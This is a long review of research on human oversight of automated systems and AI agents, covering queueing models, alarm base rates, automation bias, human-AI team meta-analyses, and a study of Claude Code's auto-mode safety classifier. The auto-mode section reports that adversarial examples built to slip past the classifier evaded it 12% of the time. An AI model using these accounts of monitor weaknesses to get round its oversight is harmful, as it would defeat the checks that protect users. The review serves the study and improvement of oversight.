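FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

WTQ is the time a machine waits in the queue while the person deals with others. WTSA is the time it waits because the person has lost situation awareness and does not realise that the machine needs help. If the machines in the example waited an average of 30 seconds in the queue and 90 seconds for the person to notice, fan-out would fall from 10 to 4.

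They measured these waits with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones followed a planned mission, and the participants had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four displays, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Problems that the participant had not yet noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was still 36% with the most automated display, so automation did not remove the problem.

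One display was meant to prevent overload by highlighting upcoming busy periods and recommending changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in need of help. Most of the time drones spent waiting for attention came from a few large queues late in the harder session, when several difficult changes of plan coincided. Only three people used each display, so the experiment is better evidence that a display can distract its users in this way than of which display is best.

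The revised formula counts some work twice, because a machine waits in the queue while the overseer is working on another one, and the formula adds that wait to the interaction time. WTSA, the wait caused by unnoticed trouble, does not have this problem, since Cummings and Mitchell recorded it only when the participant was not busy with anything else. Queueing averaged 35 seconds and WTSA averaged 264, so most of the lost capacity would remain if the queueing term were removed.

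### Rare dangers and false alarms

An alarm can reduce the load by selecting the requests that a person should read. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the alarm goes off for 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

- 100 are dangerous, and the alarm catches 90 of them
- 99,900 are safe, and the alarm goes off for 4,995 of them

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1 in 57. The alarm is still useful because the overseer reads 5,085 requests instead of 100,000. But at a minute each, reading them takes about 85 hours, and ten dangerous requests still get through unread.

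Better detection would barely change the proportion of alarms that are real. If the alarm caught every dangerous request, 1 alarm in 51 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies the same reasoning to cars, whose drivers dislike false warnings. An overseer who has dismissed fifty false alarms in a row has good statistical reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may stop reading carefully.

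### Adding a second checker

Another common remedy is to have two checkers, either people or machines. If each catches half of all errors and their misses are independent, together they miss a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) and catch 75%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and they catch 50%.

Checkers that never communicate can still miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each checker catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Two such checkers together catch 99% of the easy errors but only 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. Five catch about 70%, whereas five checkers that each caught 50% but missed errors independently would catch 97%. More checkers of the same kind mostly catch the easy errors again. A checker with a different method, such as a test that runs the code when the others only read it, may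 add more than several similar ones.

A second checker also affects false alarms. Two independent alarms like the one above catch 99% of dangerous requests if either can stop a request, but only 1 stop in 99 is justified. If both must go off, about 1 stop in 4 is justified, but they catch only 81% of dangerous requests. The better rule depends on how much harm a missed dangerous request does and how much time the overseer has.

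### When to take back control

In the queue models, the overseer deals with a request and the machine goes back to work. But sometimes a person should take over the whole task, and then has to decide when to hand it back. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for one person and one AI agent on a long project. Either the agent works alone, or, at a higher cost, the person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to put into checking.

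Their main assumption is that errors come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again. For a single kind of error, the model in its simplest form is

*r*(*t*) = *b* + (1 − *e*) × Σ φ(*t* − *s*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the error rate at time *t*, and *b* is the rate when there have been no recent errors. The sum Σ runs over all past errors, each at a time *s*. The function φ gives how much an error raises the rate after a given delay, and it shrinks as the delay grows. The checking effort *e* runs from 0 to 1. At full effort, past errors no longer cause new ones, but the basic rate *b* remains. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. The full model has two kinds of error, false claims about the project and invalid actions, and each can trigger the other.

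The aim is to maximize the project's value minus the cost of work and checking, a fee for each handover, and a penalty for erratic progress. Yan and colleagues used trial and error in a simulation to train a program to make the decisions. The program used its record of recent errors to decide how urgently to seek a handover. Because the handover came after a random delay, the model does not cover emergency stops.

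The trained program did better than either fixed arrangement. When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout (higher is better). When the person started, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control. The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started, the person's share of the time was 46% in the baseline, but 1% if errors triggered new ones half as strongly and 74% if they did so one and a half times as strongly. When the penalty for human control was raised, the program used less of it and errors increased. A larger penalty for handovers made the program more likely to leave control with whoever had started.

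The only assumption Yan and colleagues tested on real agents was that errors cluster. They took 163 recorded sessions of coding agents on five software projects, fitted the model on 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. A model that took past errors into account predicted the timing of new ones better than one that did not. The gain was 10.0 units of log likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits events, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. This evidence is modest, because only 23 of the 52 errors followed another in the same session, and on an earlier test set of 26 sessions the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

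The logs also cannot show whether a takeover would have helped. Errors may cluster because one triggers the next, or because some tasks are hard throughout. Either way, a recent error makes another more likely. But if the errors cluster only because the task is hard, checking one will not prevent the next, and the model's estimate of the value of checking is too high.

A person overseeing several agents may also be unable to take over. In *Flip-Team* (2026), a person's attempt to take control from a machine succeeds only with some probability unless the machine also requests a takeover. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) calculates how large the advantage of human control must be before a takeover occurs. Other things being equal, this threshold is four times as high for a person with a 20% chance of stepping in as for one with an 80% chance.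 Overseeing other machines reduces that chance. In the ten-machine example, when a machine stops, the overseer is already busy 78% of the time. If each agent needed human control 46% of the time, as in the baseline of Yan and colleagues, two agents would take up nearly all of one person's time.

### Fatigue and learning

The simpler models treat the overseer as equally fast and reliable all day. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) reviews studies of workers, who usually speed up when there is more to do but may tire and slow down under very heavy loads. Workers also rely more on advice from algorithms when they are busy. Small changes in speed matter a lot when the overseer has little spare time. If tiredness lengthened each interaction in the ten-machine example from 1 minute to 1.5, the time from stop to restart would rise from 3.0 minutes to 6.7, and only 5.7 machines would be running on average.

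Some newer models account for changes in the operator's performance. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator whose speed depends on a mental state such as stress or workload, with a decision aid that recommends how thoroughly to do each task. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points per request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests and a test set of 125 coding-agent actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest let 42% through.

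More human review therefore made the simulated system less safe. This result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. The exact percentages mean little because most of the test cases were hard. The formula also omits recovery, so it cannot show how much a break would help.

Learning can reduce the overseer's workload. An overseer who comes to know a machine's habits may need 30 seconds per request instead of a minute. In the ten-machine example, that would cut the overseer's busy time from 83% to 51% and keep 9.1 machines running on average. But an overseer who has learned to approve requests without reading them would also get faster, and the queue formulas treat both cases the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would help distinguish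 the two cases.

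## Experiments on one person checking one machine

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave reasons to doubt the assumption in queue models that an overseer who reaches a machine in time can put it right. The paper was about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Automation usually left the operator to check that the automatic control was working and to take over when it was not. Bainbridge argued that automation itself made people worse at both jobs.

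Taking over from a machine requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual.

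An operator who takes over must also know what the process is doing at that moment. People who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

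Bainbridge's last reason is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. The computer also works too fast for anyone to check each step, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

Bainbridge argued that the better the automation, the less practised and attentive the person who must step in. If she is right, more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them after it fails, people should check a reliable machine too little, and they should add least when the machine is better than they are. Experiments have tested all three predictions. They are less suited to testing the loss of skill over years, because a laboratory session lasts hours. On that point Bainbridge could only report a concern that the first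 operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how well people take over when an automated system fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend decisions. Some versions left the person more control than others. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide, and awareness was better among participants who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely suffered because people had stopped working through the problem and begun to receive answers passively.

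In a later experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, studied the parts of the job separately. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which the computer could take over monitoring, generating options, choosing one or carrying it out. Automating the carrying out of the chosen option helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse when the automation failed. Unlike in the earlier experiment, awareness tended to be higher with more automation.

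Single experiments of this size often disagree, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them. Each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as monitoring a process, controlling air traffic and supervising drones. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a correlation between the ranks. The correlation is +1 if every increase in automation raised the measure, −1 if every increase lowered it, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

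| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows fit Bainbridge's argument. In eight of the nine experiments that measured performance both before and after a failure, the correlation was more favourable before the failure. The ninth found no correlation before or after. The lower rows are less certain because individual experiments had opposite results. Since the method uses only ranks, the averages measure how consistently automation helped or harmed people, not how much.

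The trade-off was sharpest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 with performance after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised that where recovery matters, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin because some of the six experiments had no measure of recovery and two of the strongest results came from members of the same team.

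It is also unclear how far these experiments apply to real work. Most of the participants were students, and the failures in the second row of the table were complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than a machine that carries on and gives a wrong answer. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could use such data to predict performance in a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from the parts. If they are right, the experiments still show that the problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how well an operator would recover from a failure in a power grid.

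In a paper on when a car should ask its driver to take over, Schwarz cites data in which drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on partial automation, where the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not, and several found about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

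### Complacency and automation bias

To take over from a failing machine, a person must first notice the failure. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on people who do not notice. It covers two problems that researchers had studied separately. Complacency means checking a machine less than one should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. It leads people to overlook problems the machine did not report or to act on wrong advice.

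Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The information that would expose the machine's mistake is available, but the person does not look at it, or looks without taking it in. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias.

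Their review also revises Bainbridge's account of an overseer who drifts off because nothing is happening. In the experiments on complacency, people neglected the automation when they had several tasks at once and manual ones competed for their attention. Anyone who supervises several machines normally works under those conditions, so results from one person with one machine probably overestimate how well a person would oversee ten.

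Some of this neglect is reasonable. If a machine has been right 500 times and another task is urgent, the other task usually deserves the person's attention. But if the machine then fails, a person who made that sensible choice looks just like one who was negligent.

### When the machine is better than its checker

Experiments with AI are relevant to Bainbridge's "impossible task" because many of them measured how well the person and the machine each did alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 such experiments in papers from January 2020 to June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. Most involved an older kind of AI that classifies or predicts. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its output and a person made the final decision.

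Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving it alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns. It used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks:

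| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one would overrule the AI at the wrong times. This hypothesis is close to what Bainbridge predicted.

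The type of task also mattered. When choosing from a fixed set of options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.27). For creative tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero.

This analysis is a harsh test of oversight for two reasons. It identifies the better performer after the results are in, whereas an organisation often has to choose before it knows which will do better. It also measures average performance, so an overseer who does the job by preventing one disaster a year would count as a loss if they made routine decisions slightly worse.

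AI has changed a great deal since those experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents carried out the review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

The main pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). On this evidence, more capable machines have not closed that gap.

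The more hopeful part of the 2024 result looks weaker in the new data, however. Pairs did much better than people alone only where the AI was the stronger partner, so being good at the task may not be enough to make someone a good judge of a modern AI's output.

In the 2024 findings, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answer, but in the 2026 findings, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Explanations could produce this improvement without helping people catch more mistakes, by persuading them to follow a machine that is usually right.

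Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons between types of experiment as exploratory because the experiments differed in many ways at once. The automated review may also contain mistakes. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an AI agent from a different model family check others, which is a small audit for such a large collection. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are mostly missing.

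### One dangerous command among the prompts

In most of these experiments, the participants knew their task was to judge the machine's answers, but an overseer at an approval gate is usually trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the second situation. Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands. In auto mode, a classifier (an automatic check) examines each action instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment.

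Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded what each tester did, and Anthropic compared this with the classifier's response to the same commands.

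The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases it was the other way round. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
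| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having such a tester check the commands that the classifier let through would therefore have stopped very few more, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people stop attending to a machine that keeps behaving well. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who approved prompts without reading them may have got through more prompts, which would produce some of the decline even if nobody grew tired. Even early on, about five out of six testers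 approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't be the main reason they did so.

The results might differ for people working on their own projects. The testers had no files to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Developers who know their own code might recognise a dangerous command more easily, but to match the classifier they would have to block dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Users outside the study also approve nearly every prompt, though most of those prompts are harmless.

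A larger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic does not report how often the classifier stopped harmless commands in this study. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so without that figure nobody can tell how much useful work is lost for the extra safety. Anthropic also does not say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% is based on fewer independent tests than the number of testers suggests.

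Anthropic was also deciding whether to make auto mode the default, and it had reasons to favor doing so. Auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption, and the company reports that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic had also both built the classifier and commissioned the test. These interests don't make the counts wrong, and small design choices are unlikely to explain a difference of 800 to 6. An independent repeat that had developers work on their own code and counted false alarms would settle most of the doubts.

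The classifier also misses some harmful behaviour. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples designed to get through, and it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, it missed 7%. Because the examples were designed to evade the classifier, these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

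Auto mode also goes back to asking the person for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This fits the pattern Bainbridge described, in which the machine handles the easy cases and the person gets the hard ones after a long time without practice. However, few people read two hundred prompts a day, and someone who sees only two may read them. The study does not test which effect is stronger.

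### A clearer display

Perhaps the testers would have done better if they had seen more than a line of code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft on how to present an agent's work to the person who must check it. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to do errands and answer questions, and lists its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

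In the first study, participants ran three errands at once. The hardest was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but did not act on their doubts. One saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

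The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows clearly that the steps were reasonable, but not that the agent misread a page during one of them.

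For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the checklist to the matching steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display | Effect (*g*) and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
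| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With the new display, people who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner, but those who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of the 48 made with each display. The averages reported for each group imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display, missing 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

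The intervals are wide, and all but the one for confidence include zero. A larger study could show that the display improves accuracy or that the gain in speed was due to chance. The display may have raised confidence by making the agent's account of its work easier to read, though it gave no separate evidence that the account was true. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from that account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed to have met it, whether or not it had.

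### What has helped

Bainbridge's remedies were mostly forms of practice. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she argued that training should teach general problem-solving strategies. She pointed out that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence. Her final irony was that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

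Experiments have found that returning control to the person from time to time reduces complacency. *A Connectionist Model of Complacency and Adaptive Recovery under Automation* tries to explain these experiments with a computer model, a network of simple connected units that learns from experience. The model reproduces both complacency and the benefit of returning control. This supports the idea that complacency is a product of ordinary learning, but the model does not measure how much a given amount of manual work would help a real operator.

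The effect of training seems to depend on its content. General practice and warnings did little in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Letting people experience failures is more promising, since Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that participants who had met rare failures during training later checked the machine's advice more thoroughly. None of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined used such training, so their results may overstate the losses that well-prepared operators would suffer.

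Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if its failure rate were deliberately raised at work. Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue avoids some of this loss of trust, because the machine itself stays as reliable as before.

Another idea is to make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by imposing a delay or asking for their own judgement first. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest trying them next but did not test them. A delay would also slow down any busy system. Ten extra seconds on each of 50 prompts adds more than eight minutes, and people may look at something else while they wait instead of thinking about the answer.

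Independent information addresses the weakness of the Microsoft display more directly. Participants in the third study could use the browser freely, and many redid the agent's task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have evened out the results for the two displays. Redoing the task is a thorough check, but it loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save, and several participants said they would not check so thoroughly in everyday life. Bainbridge mentioned an early experiment with the same problem, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

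Dividing the task between the person and the AI is the best-supported remedy in the two meta-analyses, though the evidence is not strong. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the work in advance. Their gain over the better of the two alone was small and uncertain (*g* = 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs who divided the work did better on both comparisons, with people alone and with the better of the two. This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people stay aware of a task while they are actively working on it. Dividing the work is a way to get more from the pair, but somebody still has to check the machine's part for errors.

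## Experiments on groups of people and machines

An experiment with one person and one machine can't show how people divide their attention among several machines, whether they check less carefully when someone else is checking too, or whether machines change how people treat one another. Researchers have studied these questions with developers who run several agents, with pairs of checkers, and with networks of people playing simple games.

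### One developer with several agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who spent 49% of their coding time with a single agent and 45% with several at once. They usually started another session because they were waiting for the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. Eleven divided the work so that agents would not change one another's output. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

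Ten of the participants arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, but the signals they missed most often were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Sometimes they found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had not seen.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support the habits the developers described. The tool identifies which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order. It keeps a log of each session, and a dashboard marks the agents that have finished or need attention. The developer still answers each agent in its own window.

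Sixteen developers then tried it, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each did one small project with the tool and another without it, and the researchers varied the order and which project was done with the tool. Each project had six tickets (written requests for a change) and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, and another could not start until an earlier one was complete.

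| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Minutes spent | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

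Throughput rose by 63% because participants finished more tickets in less time, and at peak they supervised about one more agent. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant, though with only 16 participants, the test could have missed a modest improvement in control. The same participants reported noticing far more, on the same seven-point scale, so their awareness improved more than their sense of control.

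The interviews after the test suggest why. Knowing that an agent has stopped does not tell a developer whether a busy agent is doing the right thing. Some participants also said that tracking the agents by hand had kept them familiar with the work, because they had to reconstruct what an agent had done each time they returned to it. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". The manual tracking that the tool replaced had apparently been useful practice, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Nine participants saw no difference between the setups in how easy the output was to verify, while four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three with the ordinary setup.

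The 63% also leaves out a large part of the job, because participants did not have to review or merge the code. Long and colleagues did confirm that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code. But conflicts between agents usually appear during merging, and a developer who runs an extra agent has more code to review. Part of the gain may also have come from advice rather than the tool, since participants watched a five-minute video before using ParallelPilot that included the researchers' ideas on supervising parallel agents. Of the eight participants who used the tool first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it.

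### Where the overseer looks

Most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment occurred because the participant had not noticed that a drone needed help. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) looked more closely at how people notice trouble when they watch several machines. Ninety-six people monitored three automated displays, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, while the researchers tracked their eyes.

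Participants looked at all three displays about equally and caught about the same proportion of failures on each. The least reliable display failed on 30% of events and the most reliable on 5%, so if each handled the same number of events, participants would miss about six times as many failures on the least reliable one. An overseer with limited time should look more often at the machine that fails most.

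They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when the workload was high. Unlike a false alarm, a miss doesn't draw the overseer's attention to the display. The displays did not affect one another, which makes the task easier than supervising vehicles that share airspace or a road. There, the overseer must also notice when two properly working machines are about to get in each other's way.

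### A second pair of eyes

Adding a second checker helps a great deal if the two checkers miss errors independently. But people may check differently when they know that someone or something else is also checking.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka first measured how an automated aid affected people working alone. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and its users missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always right. Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses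 from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, then compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 41% of unreported events, as the students with the aid did, and missed them independently, both would miss the same event only 17% of the time, but the crews showed no such benefit. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed unreported events, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check.

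This comparison does not explain why the second person added so little. Crew members may have divided up the instruments, so that only one of them checked each. They may also have relied on each other or on the automation. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who did the check alone.

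Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received pictures on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects already. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the researchers supplied the marks. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board they looked at and for how long. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures but left out 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

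People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered roughly 90% of its area, and rated their own effort and sense of responsibility about equally high. Cymek and colleagues think that the people with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. A factory that monitored its inspectors by the time they spent or the area they covered would not have detected the difference in defects found.

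The result needs some caution because the reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the robot had no real effect, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The difference may also have a cause other than effort. People often overlook things they rarely find, and those with the robot had looked at 240 pictures without finding an unmarked defect, whereas those working alone had found defects throughout. If rarity is the cause, planting known defects should help, but holding each inspector personally responsible may not.

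The robot and the person together still did better than a person alone. In the last 80 pictures they found about 22.3 of the 24 defects (93%), while people working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. But if the people with the robot had searched as well as those without it, the pair would have missed only 0.8 defects instead of 1.7.

The second checker's effort also depends on how reliable the first is. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found no loafing when the first checker was moderately reliable, and people sometimes worked harder to make up for a poor one. The second check therefore seems to weaken most when the first is nearly perfect, so an organisation that improves its automatic check may make the human check after it worse.

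### The colouring game

In inspection, one checker's work passes to the next, but in a network each actor's choice also changes the choices open to its neighbours. Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, with 4,000 people recruited online for 230 games.

Each game has 20 positions, with links between some of them. Each player occupies one position and chooses green, orange or purple. Players can change colour at any time, and the group wins when no two linked players have the same colour. Players see only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. The group has five minutes, and everyone's bonus shrinks until the whole network is free of clashes, so nobody gains by solving only their own part. Every network has at least one solution, but some have only a few and others have thousands.

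Players can get stuck even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If Ann turns orange, she stops clashing with Ben but starts clashing with her orange neighbour, Carla. Purple is no better, and Ben has the same problem. Carla has no clashes, so she has no reason to move. To get unstuck, someone has to make a move that brings no immediate improvement. If Ann turns orange anyway, Carla will have a clash and may be able to turn purple, which would solve the problem.

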